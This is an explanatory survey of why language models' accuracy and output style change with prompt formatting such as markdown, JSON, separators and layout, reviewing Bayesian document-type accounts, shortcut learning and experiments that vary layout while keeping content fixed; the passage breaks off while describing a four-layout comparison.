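# Formatting sensitivity of language models and what causes it

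## What formatting is to a language model, and the rival explanations of its effects

Formatting is the layout and marking of a text, such as its headings, bullets, bold type, separators, spacing and tables. Large language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, can answer a question correctly under one layout and incorrectly under another. They also add headings and bullets that nobody asked for, and some make more mistakes when they have to answer in a fixed format. Some researchers attribute these effects to the text that models learned from, others to the later training that turns a model into an assistant, and others to the way experiments score answers. Judging between these explanations requires a little knowledge of how a model processes text and how it learns.

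### Tokens and training

A language model works on tokens, which are short strings of characters, often a word or part of a word. Tokens also include punctuation, spaces and line breaks. Given a sequence of tokens, the model computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. Software picks a likely token, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again, so the answer grows from left to right, as Xiao and Zhu (2026) explain in their textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models*.

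In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a very large corpus of web pages, books and code and adjust its parameters so that it gives more probability to the token that comes next. The result is called a base model, and it continues whatever text it receives. After a question it may write an answer or five more questions, because both occur on the web. Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers train it on demonstrations, which are instructions paired with good answers, and usually also on preferences or rewards. The rewards often come from a reward model, a second model that scores answers as human raters would. Xiao and Zhu put the demonstrations at tens or hundreds of thousands of samples, compared with billions or trillions of tokens in pretraining. They report a common view that pretraining supplies most of the model's ability and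 post-training activates it.

The experiments repeatedly use few-shot prompts and written reasoning. A few-shot prompt puts some solved examples before the new problem, and the model continues the pattern with no change to its parameters. The layout of the examples is part of that pattern, which is one reason few-shot prompts are a natural place to look for formatting effects. In written reasoning, also called chain of thought, the model writes intermediate steps before its answer. Each new token depends on the earlier ones, so the steps serve as working notes, and a format that leaves no room for them can change the answer.

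### One question in three formats

Here is a short question as plain text:

```
Question: Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature?
Options: iron, mercury, copper
```

The same question in markdown, a light markup language that uses ordinary punctuation for headings, lists, emphasis and code:

```
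## Question
Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature?

**Options**
- iron
- mercury
- copper
```

And in JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data:

```
{
  "question": "Which of these metals is liquid at room temperature?",
  "options": ["iron", "mercury", "copper"]
}
```

All three versions contain one question and its three options, so they have the same structure, meaning the parts of a text and the relations between them. They differ in markup, the characters that encode the formatting. The first version separates the options with commas, the second with hyphens and line breaks, and the third with quotation marks and brackets.

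A person who uses a chat program never sees the markdown version as printed above, because the client program turns the number signs into a large heading and the hyphens into bullets. *FMBench* (2026), a benchmark of markdown output, describes markdown as the usual exchange format for chat assistants, partly because different clients can render it consistently. The model receives the number signs, asterisks and line breaks as tokens in the same stream as the words, so a bold word reaches it as a word with two asterisks on either side. Many models also accept images and could process a screenshot of the page, but that is a different input. The model also writes its output as plain characters, including the markdown symbols, and the client renders them.

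Markup is made of tokens, so it lengthens the text a model has to process. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on a family of open models, compared ways of describing software tools to a model and found that markdown took 18.5% fewer tokens than JSON for the same tools. The same mark can also have different meanings, which only the surrounding text distinguishes. A number sign at the start of a line opens a heading in markdown and a comment in the programming language Python. Lee and Kang (2026) point out in *LatentMD* that, within one markdown answer, a row of three backticks can wrap the whole answer, set off code inside it, or appear as an example in an explanation of markdown.

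Researchers can also easily change a text's content by accident when they change its format. Early versions of the software behind *K2-Horizon* dropped or distorted some information when they converted tool descriptions out of JSON. Fixing this raised accuracy on a test of tool use from 74.65% to 76.98%. Anyone who had compared the formats before the fix would have attributed the difference to formatting. Experiments therefore need matched rewrites, which are versions of a text that differ in only one feature.

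### Three phenomena that people run together

In the strict sense, a language model is format-sensitive if its output changes when the formatting of the prompt changes but the content does not. *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) defines a grammar of prompt formats. It treats two formats as equivalent if they have the same field names in the same arrangement and differ only in details such as capitalization, separators, spacing and numbering style. The paper measures sensitivity by the spread, which is a model's best score minus its worst across equivalent formats of one task. For one 2023 model, the spread reached 76 percentage points on some tasks.

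Assistants tend to use markdown when people specify no format, but a sentence in the prompt can switch this default off. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) had twelve assistants from five companies write essays on everyday topics, then write them again with an instruction to use flowing prose and no markdown. Headings, bullets and bold type disappeared from the essays of eleven models and almost disappeared from those of the twelfth.

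Requiring a format can also reduce accuracy, which is a separate effect. In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) define the tax as performance with free-form answers minus performance when a format is required. A developer can impose a format by asking for it, or by constrained decoding, which blocks at each step every token that would break the format. In the paper's tests of open-weight models, the request alone caused most of the loss.

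These three phenomena can occur independently. A model may fill every answer with bullets yet perform no worse when it has to write JSON, and a model that performs well with any prompt layout may do badly when it has to produce a particular layout itself. An explanation of one phenomenon may not apply to the others, and much confusion comes from treating evidence about one as evidence about all three.

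### Five explanations and what each predicts

Perhaps the most obvious explanation is that models learn associations with formatting in pretraining. Headings and bullets are common in software documentation, and "Q:" and "A:" are common in quizzes, so these marks shift the model towards the kind of text they usually came with. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue more generally in *Embers of Autoregression* that a system that learned by predicting internet text should do better when the task and the text are probable. For example, GPT-4 correctly multiplied a number by 9/5 and added 32, the conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but went wrong with 7/5 and 31. If this explains formatting effects, they should already exist in base models and track how often a format occurs in the corpus. A rare format should do worse than a common one even if it shows the structure just as clearly. McCoy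 and colleagues also found that the probability of the input matters less than that of the output, which is a reason not to expect a large effect from an odd-looking prompt alone.

Post-training could instead cause these effects. If raters prefer tidy answers with headings, or if demonstrations of tool use always come in JSON, the model learns to behave in a particular way when it encounters those formats. The effect should then differ between models that share a base model but had different post-training, and it should depend on the formats used in post-training, whatever the pretraining corpus contains. Parikh (2026), in *Structured Output Collapses Answer Diversity Across 44 Language Models*, ran a test of this kind, asking models to name any tree, any colour and so on, first with no required format and then in a given one. Models gave the most common answers more often when asked for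 JSON or XML, the formats in which assistants learn to call tools. YAML and CSV, which models mostly read and seldom answer in, had no reliable effect, and plain square brackets had the opposite effect to JSON and XML. These results seem to point to post-training. But when the prompt was just to pick a word, all four data formats made the answers less varied, and Parikh concludes that both post-training and the pretraining corpus contribute.

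Formatting might also affect a model by giving it useful information, such as which instruction belongs to which example and where a quotation ends, which the model may use much as a person does. In that case, any markup that shows the same grouping should help about equally, and it should help most where the grouping is hard to recover from the words. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026) found evidence against the simplest version of this idea, that visible structure helps in general. It compared prose, plain text, markdown and tables in very long prompts. Prose did not come last, as the preregistered prediction had said it would, and the best format for one model and prompt length was the worst for another. Models may still use structure, since they may have recovered it from the prose without the help of markup.

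The fourth explanation, which applies only to required formats, is that producing valid JSON and solving a hard problem at the same time may draw on one limited capacity. *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026) predicts that a model loses accuracy only when it works near its limits, and that most of the loss goes away if the model reasons freely first and formats afterwards. The results mostly fit, with no significant losses on school arithmetic and large ones for some models on competition problems. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5 did about equally well on the hard problems in free form, and only Haiku lost accuracy under JSON, much of it because its answers ran out of space. Their free-form scores did not show which of the two was near its limit. Without an independent measure of spare capacity, the explanation risks becoming circular, because "near its limits" would just mean "loses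 accuracy".

Finally, the effect may come from how answers are scored. Scoring programs look for answers in a certain form, which models do not always use. *Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) describes recent models that gave the letter of the chosen option in bold or in angle brackets, or wrote out the option without its letter. The strict scoring rule accepted none of these. If this is the cause, the effect should shrink when answers are judged by meaning. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) replaced rigid scoring with a second language model as judge, and much of the variation between prompts disappeared.

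Not all of these explanations are rivals. Faulty scoring cannot explain why models tend to use markdown, because the bullets are in the output however it is scored. Pretraining and post-training can both contribute to the same behaviour. Freeburg found 28 markdown features in ten samples from the base model of Llama 3.1 8B, so post-training had an existing tendency to amplify or suppress.

### Marks and structure

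Formatting effects can come from both the training data and reasoning, though people often ask which one is responsible. A model learns everything it can do with a heading in training, including any reasoning it does about headings. Knowing that an ability came from training therefore doesn't tell us what the ability responds to. A student who learned from textbooks that bold words matter may have picked up a trick for passing exams or may have understood what a definition is for, and the textbooks are the source in either case.

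Experiments can test whether the model's behaviour follows the structure or only the marks that usually accompany it. In the metals example, replacing the hyphens with numbers keeps the structure the same, so the answer should stay the same too. Moving mercury under a second heading, "Withdrawn options", leaves every hyphen in place, but the right answer is now that none of the remaining options qualifies. A model comprehends formatting, in this limited sense, to the extent that its output stays the same in the first case, changes correctly in the second, and is unaffected by marks that have no structural role, such as the number sign in front of a Python comment. This implies nothing about experience or understanding in any richer sense.

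*The Announcement Carries the Cue* (Freeburg, 2026) measured how well five base models predicted the prose that follows chapter headings in novels and works of argument. The headings were given in markdown, given as bare lines, or deleted, and the later prose was identical throughout. Replacing the markdown headings with bare lines made no measurable difference. Deleting the heading lines made the following prose harder to predict, even though the deletions were confined to books whose headings are mere labels such as "CHAPTER IV." A bare heading is still a visible cue, and the models did not fully make up for its absence by using the story itself.

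Other results go the opposite way. In *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025) trained models on facts in fixed sentence patterns, with each pattern tied to one subject area. They then tested the models on sentences that kept the pattern but broke the meaning, such as "Where is Paris undefined?" A model with 7 billion parameters scored 0.92 on the original wording and 0.90 when antonyms changed the meaning, but only 0.51 when a meaningful sentence used another subject's pattern. It scored 0.22 on random words in the same grammatical pattern, so the pattern alone was not sufficient. The researchers planted the association on purpose, and it concerns grammar rather than layout. Still, the experiment shows how a model can look competent while following the wrong feature, and the same design works for headings and lists.

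Lee and Kang asked nine models, most of them from 2024 and 2025, to write markdown documents containing code. In 38.0% of the complete answers on their main set of prompts, the content passed the checks but the boundaries of the code blocks were wrong, typically because the models used the same row of backticks for both the outer and the inner block. Using tildes for the outer block raised the share of correct boundaries from 7.2% to 37.0%. The models rarely had this trouble in JSON, where the opening and closing brackets are different characters. How well they handled nesting therefore depended a good deal on whether the marks themselves distinguished the levels.

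## What next-token training predicts about formatting

A base model learns from many kinds of documents, and the text that follows the same words can differ between them. After a chemistry question, an exam answer key usually gives the right answer, while a forum thread may give a joke or a confident mistake. The wording of the question often isn't enough to identify the kind of document, but the layout provides more evidence. A model that predicts text well should therefore use layout, which makes it somewhat sensitive to format even if training has gone as intended.

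### Format as evidence about the kind of document

Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021) formalize this idea in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*. They treat every document as the product of a hidden "concept", such as the usual pattern of a short biography, which a model must infer to predict what comes next. A prompt that gives the nationalities of Einstein and Gandhi and then ends with "Marie Curie was" fits the biography pattern, so the model continues with "Polish". The probability of an output is the average of its probabilities under each concept, weighted by how probable that concept is given the prompt.

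For formatting, it helps to split the prompt into its content x and its format f. If z is the type of document and y the answer, then:

```
P(y | x, f) = sum over z of  P(y | x, z) × P(z | x, f)
```

The first factor is the probability of the answer in a document of type z. The second is the probability that the document is of type z, given the content and the format. Format appears only in the second factor because we assume for simplicity that it doesn't affect the answer's probability once the type is known.

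As an example with invented numbers, suppose there are only two types of document, exam pages and forum threads, and that the model would answer a set of questions correctly 90% of the time on an exam page and 60% in a forum thread. One format makes "exam page" 80% likely, and another makes it 20% likely.

```
Format 1:  0.80 × 0.90 + 0.20 × 0.60 = 0.84
Format 2:  0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.66
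```

Accuracy differs by 18 percentage points, although the model has the same parameters and the same knowledge of chemistry in both cases. It gives more wrong answers in the second format because wrong answers are more common in the kind of text it is predicting. (The sums assume that the software samples answers in proportion to their probability. If it always takes the likeliest answer, a change of format does nothing to most questions and reverses the answer to those that were nearly tied.)

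The gap is the difference between the two accuracies, 0.30, times the shift in the probability of an exam page, 0.60. It disappears if the model answers equally well in both types of document, and it shrinks if the content already makes one type much more likely. By Bayes' rule, the odds of an exam page are the odds from the content alone, times the ratio of the format's frequency on exam pages to its frequency in forum threads. In the example, the odds from the content are even, and each format is four times as common in one type as in the other. If the content made an exam page 99 times as likely as a forum thread, the same two formats would give accuracies of 89.9% and 88.8%. Format should therefore matter most in short, ambiguous prompts.

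Xie and colleagues partly rule out format sensitivity by assumption in their proof, which was not intended to explain it. They assume that no separator between examples, such as a line break, is much more likely under one concept than under another. The separator still adds an error term, which the information in the examples must outweigh. Longer examples usually carry more information, so they should make an odd separator less harmful.

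Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, tested something close to the exam-and-forum example with real text. For the first 90% of pretraining, they put each document's web domain in front of it. They then gave a model with 1.6 billion parameters common-sense questions with no solved examples. It answered 60.9% correctly when the prompt began with the address of a trivia site, 53.6% with that of the message board 4chan, and 54.7% with no address. For an ordinary model trained without the domains, putting a suitable invented address before each of ten tests raised the average score only from 55.7% to 55.8%. An address is a much more explicit label than a row of bullets, so the size of the effect doesn't carry over to formatting. But the experiment shows that a few tokens with no bearing on a question can change the answer once training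 has associated them with a kind of source.

Style may work in a similar way. *Personas as a Way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models* (2023) hypothesizes that models infer from a text whether its writer belongs to a truthful group, and formal style is one trait its members might share.

### When the response is a mistake

Sometimes a model should respond to format because the format is part of the text's meaning. In Python, a line break ends a comment, so moving a few words to the next line can turn them from a comment into code. In rhymed verse, line breaks show where the rhymes belong. The simplifying assumption above fails in these cases.

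Varying answer quality according to whether a prompt looks like an exam or a forum thread is rational for a system that predicts web pages, because layout and quality were associated in the training corpus. It is a mistake for an assistant, because someone who pastes a question in the layout of a forum thread still wants the right answer.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) call a rule of this kind a shortcut, because it works on data like the training data but fails when conditions change. They trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement but could only guess when the shapes moved, because it had learned the positions. The training pictures contained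 no evidence that people meant the shapes. Similarly, next-token training does not teach a model to prefer the answer a user wants over the one that usually follows such a layout.

### The embers argument and its later test

McCoy and colleagues start from the same training task but emphasize the probability of the answer. By Bayes' rule, the best continuation of an input is the output that maximizes P(input | output) × P(output). A simple cipher has only one correct decoding, so the first term alone should determine the answer, however probable the decoded sentence is. But a neural network estimates that term imperfectly, so several outputs remain plausible and the model favors the more probable ones. On a cipher that shifts each letter by 13 places, GPT-4's accuracy was 51% when the answer was a probable sentence and 13% when it was an improbable string of words.

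The input's probability should matter mainly when a task depends on experience with that particular input, which makes the result of their formatting experiment surprising. GPT-4 had to multiply pairs of three-digit numbers, written in four ways:

| How the numbers were written | GPT-4's accuracy |
|---|---|
| Digits | 46% |
| Lowercase words | 39% |
| Words in capitals | 35% |
| Words in alternating capitals | 17% |

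The numbers and their correct products were the same in all four styles, so the probability of the answer can't explain the differences. For GPT-4, though, only the gaps between alternating capitals and the other three styles were statistically significant. Alternating capitals break familiar words into unusual tokens, so the model may have had trouble reading the numbers. The result is good evidence that a bizarre format can hurt performance, but weak evidence about ordinary choices such as bullets or numbered lists.

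Another of their tests seems at first to fit the document-type account better. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both applied the Celsius-to-Fahrenheit formula more accurately when a sentence in the prompt said what the formula was for. But a sentence that said only that the task was to return an answer based on an input also helped, though it added no information. Perhaps it made the prompt look more like a worked exercise, but that is a guess after the fact, and the account could accommodate many such guesses.

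These results all came from 2023 models that answered immediately. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), from the same group, tested o1-preview, an early OpenAI model trained to use written reasoning. The answer's probability still affected accuracy, which on the cipher ranged from 47% for the least probable sentences to 92% for the most probable. The model also tended to use more reasoning tokens on improbable answers.

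The scores of o1-preview on common and rare versions of a task were now about equal, partly because the tasks had become too easy. When every word in a list began with the letter "i", the model sorted the list into alphabetical order more accurately than into reverse order. It formed acronyms almost perfectly from either the first or the second letters of words, but used far more tokens for the second letters. The researchers left out the more expensive tests and did not report rerunning the one on number formats. The follow-up therefore shows that next-token prediction can still influence a model trained to reason, but it does not show how much of the formatting effect survived.

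### A bound on how far two prompts can diverge

In *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, Liu and Chu (2026) look at what happens inside a model when two prompts have the same meaning. At each layer, the model represents the prompt as a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Let h0 and h1 be the hidden states for the two prompts, and let y be the correct next token.

The first is a Taylor expansion, which approximates a curve near a point by a straight line. The slope is the gradient g, which measures how fast the log probability of y changes as each number in h0 changes:

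```
log P(y | h1) − log P(y | h0)  ≈  g · (h1 − h0)
```

The next step uses the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the product on the right can't be larger than the lengths of its two parts multiplied together:

```
| log P(y | h1) − log P(y | h0) |  ≤  ‖g‖ × ‖h1 − h0‖
```

If either the distance between the two prompts' hidden states or the length of the gradient is close to zero, the prompts must give y nearly the same probability. In Llama 3.2 3B, the distance grew from almost nothing in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. The gradient shrank, but not enough to compensate, so the bound rose. Liu and Chu contrast this with an image classifier, whose middle layers pull pictures of the same class together.

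The contrast is less surprising given what each network has to predict. A classifier can discard everything about a picture except its class, but a language model has to continue a markdown document in markdown and a plain one in plain text, so it can't treat the two as the same. Small surface changes, such as an extra space or a flipped capital, usually moved the hidden states further than replacing the same number of words with synonyms did, and typing errors moved them furthest.

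Liu and Chu also overwrote one prompt's hidden state with the other's partway through the model. In Qwen1.5 4B, the average difference in log probability fell from 2.49 to 1.66 with a swap a quarter of the way through, and to 0.73 with one at three quarters. The drop from 2.49 to 0.73 means the probabilities went from differing by a factor of about twelve to a factor of about two. A later swap should reduce the difference somewhat in any case, because it leaves less computation in which the prompts can diverge.

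Their most quoted finding concerns logits, the raw token scores that a model converts to probabilities. They combined 12 prompt templates with 500 questions from each of four multiple-choice tests, and calculated how much of the variation in the logits came from the template and how much from the question. The template accounted for more than the question did in nine of the eleven models. The exceptions were the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

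This result is less serious than it sounds. Some of the templates end with "Answer:", while others stop after the last option, where a letter is a much less likely next token. A template can also raise the scores of A, B, C and D together, which changes the logits a lot without changing the chosen answer. And the templates differ in wording as well as layout, so the share of the change caused by formatting is unknown.

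A high bound allows a large change but doesn't guarantee one, because the hidden states may differ in a direction that has no effect on the answer. The straight-line approximation is also reliable only for small distances, and 70 may not be small. Within each model family, a higher average bound did go with more answers that switched between right and wrong, which is some reassurance. But the bound doesn't show which of two formats will do better, or whether pretraining or post-training drove the hidden states apart. Under the document-type account, the better format should be the one that usually accompanies good answers.

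### Why a rare cue can matter more than a common one

In the Bayesian calculation, a mark's influence depends on how much more often it occurs in one type of document than in another, so the most common marks in a corpus need not have the most influence. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that blank lines occur in 90% of exam pages and 80% of forum threads. Starting from even odds, a blank line raises the probability of an exam page only to 53%. A phrase such as "[2 marks]" that occurs in 1% of exam pages and 0.01% of forum threads raises it to 99%.

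A model still has to learn the association, and there is evidence that its reliability matters more than its frequency in learning too. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, studied induction heads, components that copy patterns from earlier in a text. If token Y followed token X before, an induction head makes Y more likely the next time X appears. A few-shot prompt that repeats "Q:" and "A:" contains many such patterns.

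The researchers trained 60 small models on artificial text, varying how often a token A recurred (frequency) and how often B followed it again when it did (reliability). Induction heads formed when A recurred at 10% of positions and B followed 90% of the time, but not when the percentages were swapped, even though the text contained the same number of repeated pairs. In the fitted equation, reliability had more than twice the weight of frequency.

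How much a network relies on a feature also depends on how easily the network can extract it. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, call this availability and separate it from how well the feature predicts the answer. In one of their experiments, one feature was right 90% of the time and another 85%, but the less reliable feature was 64 times as strong in the input. The networks relied on it more than an ideal classifier would have. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a shortcut became more available as its correlation with the right answer rose. These experiments used artificial data and images, so they apply to language models only by analogy.

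Freeburg points out that a markdown heading is easy to detect, because it is a literal token, and reliable, because in narrative books it almost always falls at a real boundary. Excluding known typographic ornaments, 96.7% of the marks fell at real boundaries, though the marks made up only 0.065% of the tokens. Without a heading, a model would have to infer a new chapter from a change of scene or the end of a plot thread. Bare heading lines worked as well as markdown ones in Freeburg's tests, so models probably use the short isolated line as their cue, with or without a number sign.

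A cue this dependable may also keep a model from learning to do without it. When Gao and colleagues supplied web addresses throughout pretraining, the model scored 28.8% on a set of hard science questions without an address, against 42.7% for an ordinary model. They avoided the loss by leaving the addresses out of the last 10% of training. In experiments with artificial grammars, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with such labels were worse than other models at inferring a document's hidden properties from a short prompt, but about as good with a long one. Freeburg suspects that headings similarly weaken a model's ability to follow unmarked prose. Testing this would require training pairs of models on the same books, one with the headings and one without.

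## Experiments that change a prompt's layout and keep its content

The most direct way to measure format sensitivity is to give a model the same questions in several layouts and compare its scores. Since 2023 researchers have done this with changes ranging from one punctuation mark to the layout of a half-million-token document. The scores often differ, but a layout that helps one model may hurt another. Any explanation of format sensitivity has to account for both the size of the effect and why it varies between models.

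### Building formats from a grammar

Sclar and colleagues generated their prompts from a grammar so that software could change the layout without changing the wording. The basic unit is a field, which consists of a name such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. A comma, a line break or some other mark joins one field to the next. For lists of options, the grammar also specifies the numbering style (such as 1, A or II) and the marks around each number, as in "(A)" or "[A]".

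Other rules keep the comparison fair. If the options change from A and B to I and II, the instruction and the solved examples change to match. Each task keeps the same examples in the same order across layouts. The grammar also excludes layouts that few people would write, such as one with a line break after every field name but none between the fields.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model answers the same 1,000 questions in four equivalent formats:

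```
Passage: ...   Answer: ...      62%
PASSAGE: ...   ANSWER: ...      58%
Passage - ...  Answer - ...     71%
Passage ...    Answer ...       66%

Spread = 71 − 58 = 13 percentage points
```

The spread uses only the highest and lowest scores, so testing more formats can raise it but not lower it. Sclar and colleagues estimate that going from 10 formats to 20 would add at least 5 points to the spread on about 17% of tasks. The spread also includes chance variation. If a model guessed at random on 1,000 two-option questions in each of ten formats, the best format would score about 5 points above the worst on average, even though no format was better than another. Real models are less random than that, so chance should usually contribute less.

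### Searching for the best and worst format

Testing 320 formats on 1,000 questions each would take 320,000 answers per task. FormatSpread, the search program from the same paper, needs fewer because it treats the search as a bandit problem, in which a gambler must divide a limited number of plays among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each format is a machine, and each play tests that format on a small batch of new questions.

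The program keeps a probability distribution over each format's true accuracy, initially centered on the accuracy of the task's original format. It draws one value at random from each distribution, tests the format with the highest draw on 20 questions, and updates that format's distribution with the results. Promising formats therefore get more tests. A format with few results still has a wide distribution, so it sometimes has the highest draw and gets tested too.

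The search uses half of its budget to find the best format and the other half to find the worst. The second half keeps all the earlier results but uses the lowest draw instead of the highest. With 51,200 answers, the search came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the same number of answers equally among the formats gave an error of 4 points.

### Large effects that carry over poorly

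Sclar and colleagues used 53 tasks, 19 multiple-choice and 34 classification. Across their models, the median spread in accuracy over ten randomly chosen formats was 7.5 points, more than chance would produce even if each answer had a 50% probability of being correct. The largest spread was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B. The effect persisted with more solved examples, larger models and instruction tuning. GPT-3.5 had a median spread of 6.4 points over 320 formats, with a maximum of 56.

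The most extreme results need some caution. Across 320 formats, LLaMA-2-70B's accuracy on one task ranged from 4% to 92%. The task had two options, so guessing would have scored about 50%. At 4%, the model ranked the wrong option first almost every time, which looks more like trouble with the option labels than a loss of knowledge. In another task, removing the colons after "passage" and "answer" raised accuracy from 4% to 83% when the researchers compared the probabilities of the valid answers. When they checked the text the model wrote, the version with colons did better, by 61% to 33%. These cases give some support to Hua and colleagues' objection that scoring inflates the measured sensitivity.

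Format could also change which of two models looked better. Sclar and colleagues compared LLaMA-2-13B and LLaMA-2-70B across formats. When one model led by at least 2 points in one format, the other led by at least 2 points in a different format about 14% of the time. In 76% of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant. A comparison that uses a single format can therefore give a clear result that another reasonable format would reverse.

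The researchers then tested whether a format that was better for one model was also better for another. Two models would agree on nearly all pairs of formats if formats were good or bad in themselves, and on half if the models' preferences were unrelated. LLaMA-2-7B agreed with LLaMA-2-13B on 57% of pairs and with Falcon-7B, a model from another developer, on 56%. Falcon-7B agreed with its own instruction-trained version on 61%. This agreement is weak, even allowing for the many pairs that probably had almost the same accuracy. The order of those pairs would be close to random, so the figures understate how well large differences carry over.

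Successive small changes didn't affect accuracy in any regular way either. Sclar and colleagues changed one setting of a format, then another, and checked whether accuracy rose both times or fell both times. It did in 32% of the multiple-choice cases and 34% of the others, close to the one-third expected if the three scores were in random order. Someone who improves a prompt by adding a colon therefore learns little about what a further change will do.

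### Formats remain visible inside the model

Sclar and colleagues also checked whether the layout is still detectable in LLaMA-2-7B when the model is about to answer. For 1,000 questions in each of ten formats, they recorded the last hidden state, from which the model computes the first token of the answer. They compressed each hidden state from 4,096 numbers to 100 and trained a classifier to identify the format from those. The classifier was right at least 98% of the time on each of the 31 tasks.

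To test whether scores varied more when formats were easier to tell apart, the researchers compressed the hidden state further, to the two directions in which it varied most. They measured how well the classifier could still distinguish the formats on each task and compared that with the task's spread in scores. Across tasks, the correlation was 0.42 with one solved example in the prompt and 0.56 with five. Format thus tended to be more prominent in the hidden state on tasks where it affected accuracy more. The correlation doesn't show that the information about format caused the errors. The formats might be easy to distinguish because they already lead to different answers.

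### Markdown, JSON and YAML

He, Rungta and colleagues (2024), in *Does Prompt Formatting Have Any Impact on LLM Performance?*, made larger changes. They wrote the same instructions, examples and questions in plain text, markdown, JSON and YAML (which shows structure by indentation), and tested them on two versions each of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of school and professional subjects, both GPT-3.5 models scored highest with JSON, at about 60%, and lowest with markdown, at about 50%. Both GPT-4 models scored highest with markdown and lowest with JSON.

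The two GPT-3.5 models, which differed in how much text they could accept, had the same best format on all seven tests. GPT-3.5 and the older GPT-4 model shared a best format on only two. The format preferences were therefore not just noise, but they mostly did not carry over from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. GPT-4 was usually less sensitive than GPT-3.5. One large exception was a test of writing short programs, on which the older GPT-4 model scored 76% with plain text and 22% with JSON.

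### One character between examples

In *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025) varied only the character between the solved examples in a few-shot prompt, using the line break and 29 punctuation marks and symbols. For four open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, the accuracy gap between the best and worst separators was 16 to 29 points on MMLU, but only 2 to 10 points on ARC-Challenge, a test of school science. The larger of two Llama models had a slightly smaller gap than the other on MMLU, but a larger one on a test of common sense (40 points versus 29).

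GPT-4o had the largest spread between its best and worst characters on MMLU, almost 46 points, with 79% for the "@" sign and 33% for the question mark. Without the two worst characters, the question mark and the colon, its spread would have been about 18 points. Gemma's spread on ARC-Challenge came mostly from the line break, which scored 70% while all the other characters scored 59% to 62%. A large spread can therefore occur whether a model's accuracy changes with every character or with only one.

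In the paper's full MMLU results for the three smaller models, Qwen leads with most separators and Gemma with the rest, including the line break. Llama never comes first when all three use the same separator. The rankings therefore change less freely than the paper suggests when it states that a choice of separator can put any model in the lead.

Familiarity explains part of the pattern. Line breaks were by far the most common of the five separators that Su and colleagues counted in a public post-training dataset, and they were among the best choices for most models. But the exclamation mark did best on MMLU for three of the four open models, and few people would use it to separate examples. Some of the effect may come from a change in meaning, because the separator comes straight after the answer to an example, where "B!" looks confident and "B?" looks doubtful. The question mark was the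 worst separator for three of the four open models on the common-sense test, and for Gemma and GPT-4o on MMLU. Su and colleagues didn't test whether meaning explains these results.

Another problem is that every separator except the line break puts one example's answer on the same line as the next example's question. To help the models find the boundary, Su and colleagues named the separator in the prompt's opening sentence. Qwen's average on MMLU rose from 50% to 64%, which suggests that until then it often had difficulty detecting where an example ended.

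The remedy did not always make models less sensitive. On the common-sense test, the smaller Llama model's average rose from 30% to 58%, but its spread grew from 29 points to 46. Its score also rose from 51% to 73% with line breaks, where the boundaries were already easy to see. The new sentence also described the prompt as multiple-choice questions with answers, which may have helped in itself.

Su and colleagues also looked for a mechanism, using a task in which the prompt lists keys with their values and the model has to find the value of one key. Llama 3.1 8B scored from 0% to 95% depending on the separator. The researchers compared line breaks with spaces by removing parts of the input and measuring how the output changed. By this measure, the correct key's score was 25% higher with line breaks than with spaces. The score reflects how much the answer depends on the key, not the attention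 weights inside the model, although the researchers describe the result as steering the model's attention. A model that solves the task must depend on the correct key, so the result confirms that line breaks helped the lookup but doesn't show how.

They then tried to remove the sensitivity by training Llama 3.2 3B on instructions with randomly varied separators. This didn't help: the model still had a spread of 2.2 points on MMLU, compared with 1.2 points after ordinary instruction training. More strikingly, both spreads were small. The reason is unclear because the paper gives no scores for this model before the training, but high sensitivity to separators is evidently not inevitable.

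### Invented facts in four layouts

*Prompt Design at Scale*, from July 2026, covers much newer models and much longer prompts. The five models were Claude Sonnet 5, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and two open Qwen models. Its documents describe 8,780 imaginary solar systems, guilds and creatures, which a program without any language model generated from lists of syllables and ranges of numbers. No model could have learned these facts in training, so a correct answer had to come from the prompt. An entry in the four layouts looks roughly like this (the names here are made up for illustration):

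```
Markdown:
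## System Orvel
- **Star:** Teshka
- **Discoverer:** Ilan Mork

Plain text:
System Orvel
Star: Teshka
Discoverer: Ilan Mork

Prose:
The Orvel system has a star named Teshka. Ilan Mork discovered it.

Table:
System Orvel
| Attribute | Value |
|---|---|
| Star | Teshka |
| Discoverer | Ilan Mork |
```

The comparison between markdown and plain text is the cleanest, because the two versions differ only in the marks. The prose version removes the line breaks within an entry, but it also adds verbs and pronouns and may state more explicitly which fact belongs to which name. If a model does better or worse with prose than with plain text, the layout may not be the reason. Markdown and the table both show the structure with marks, so a difference between them would suggest that the kind of marks matters.

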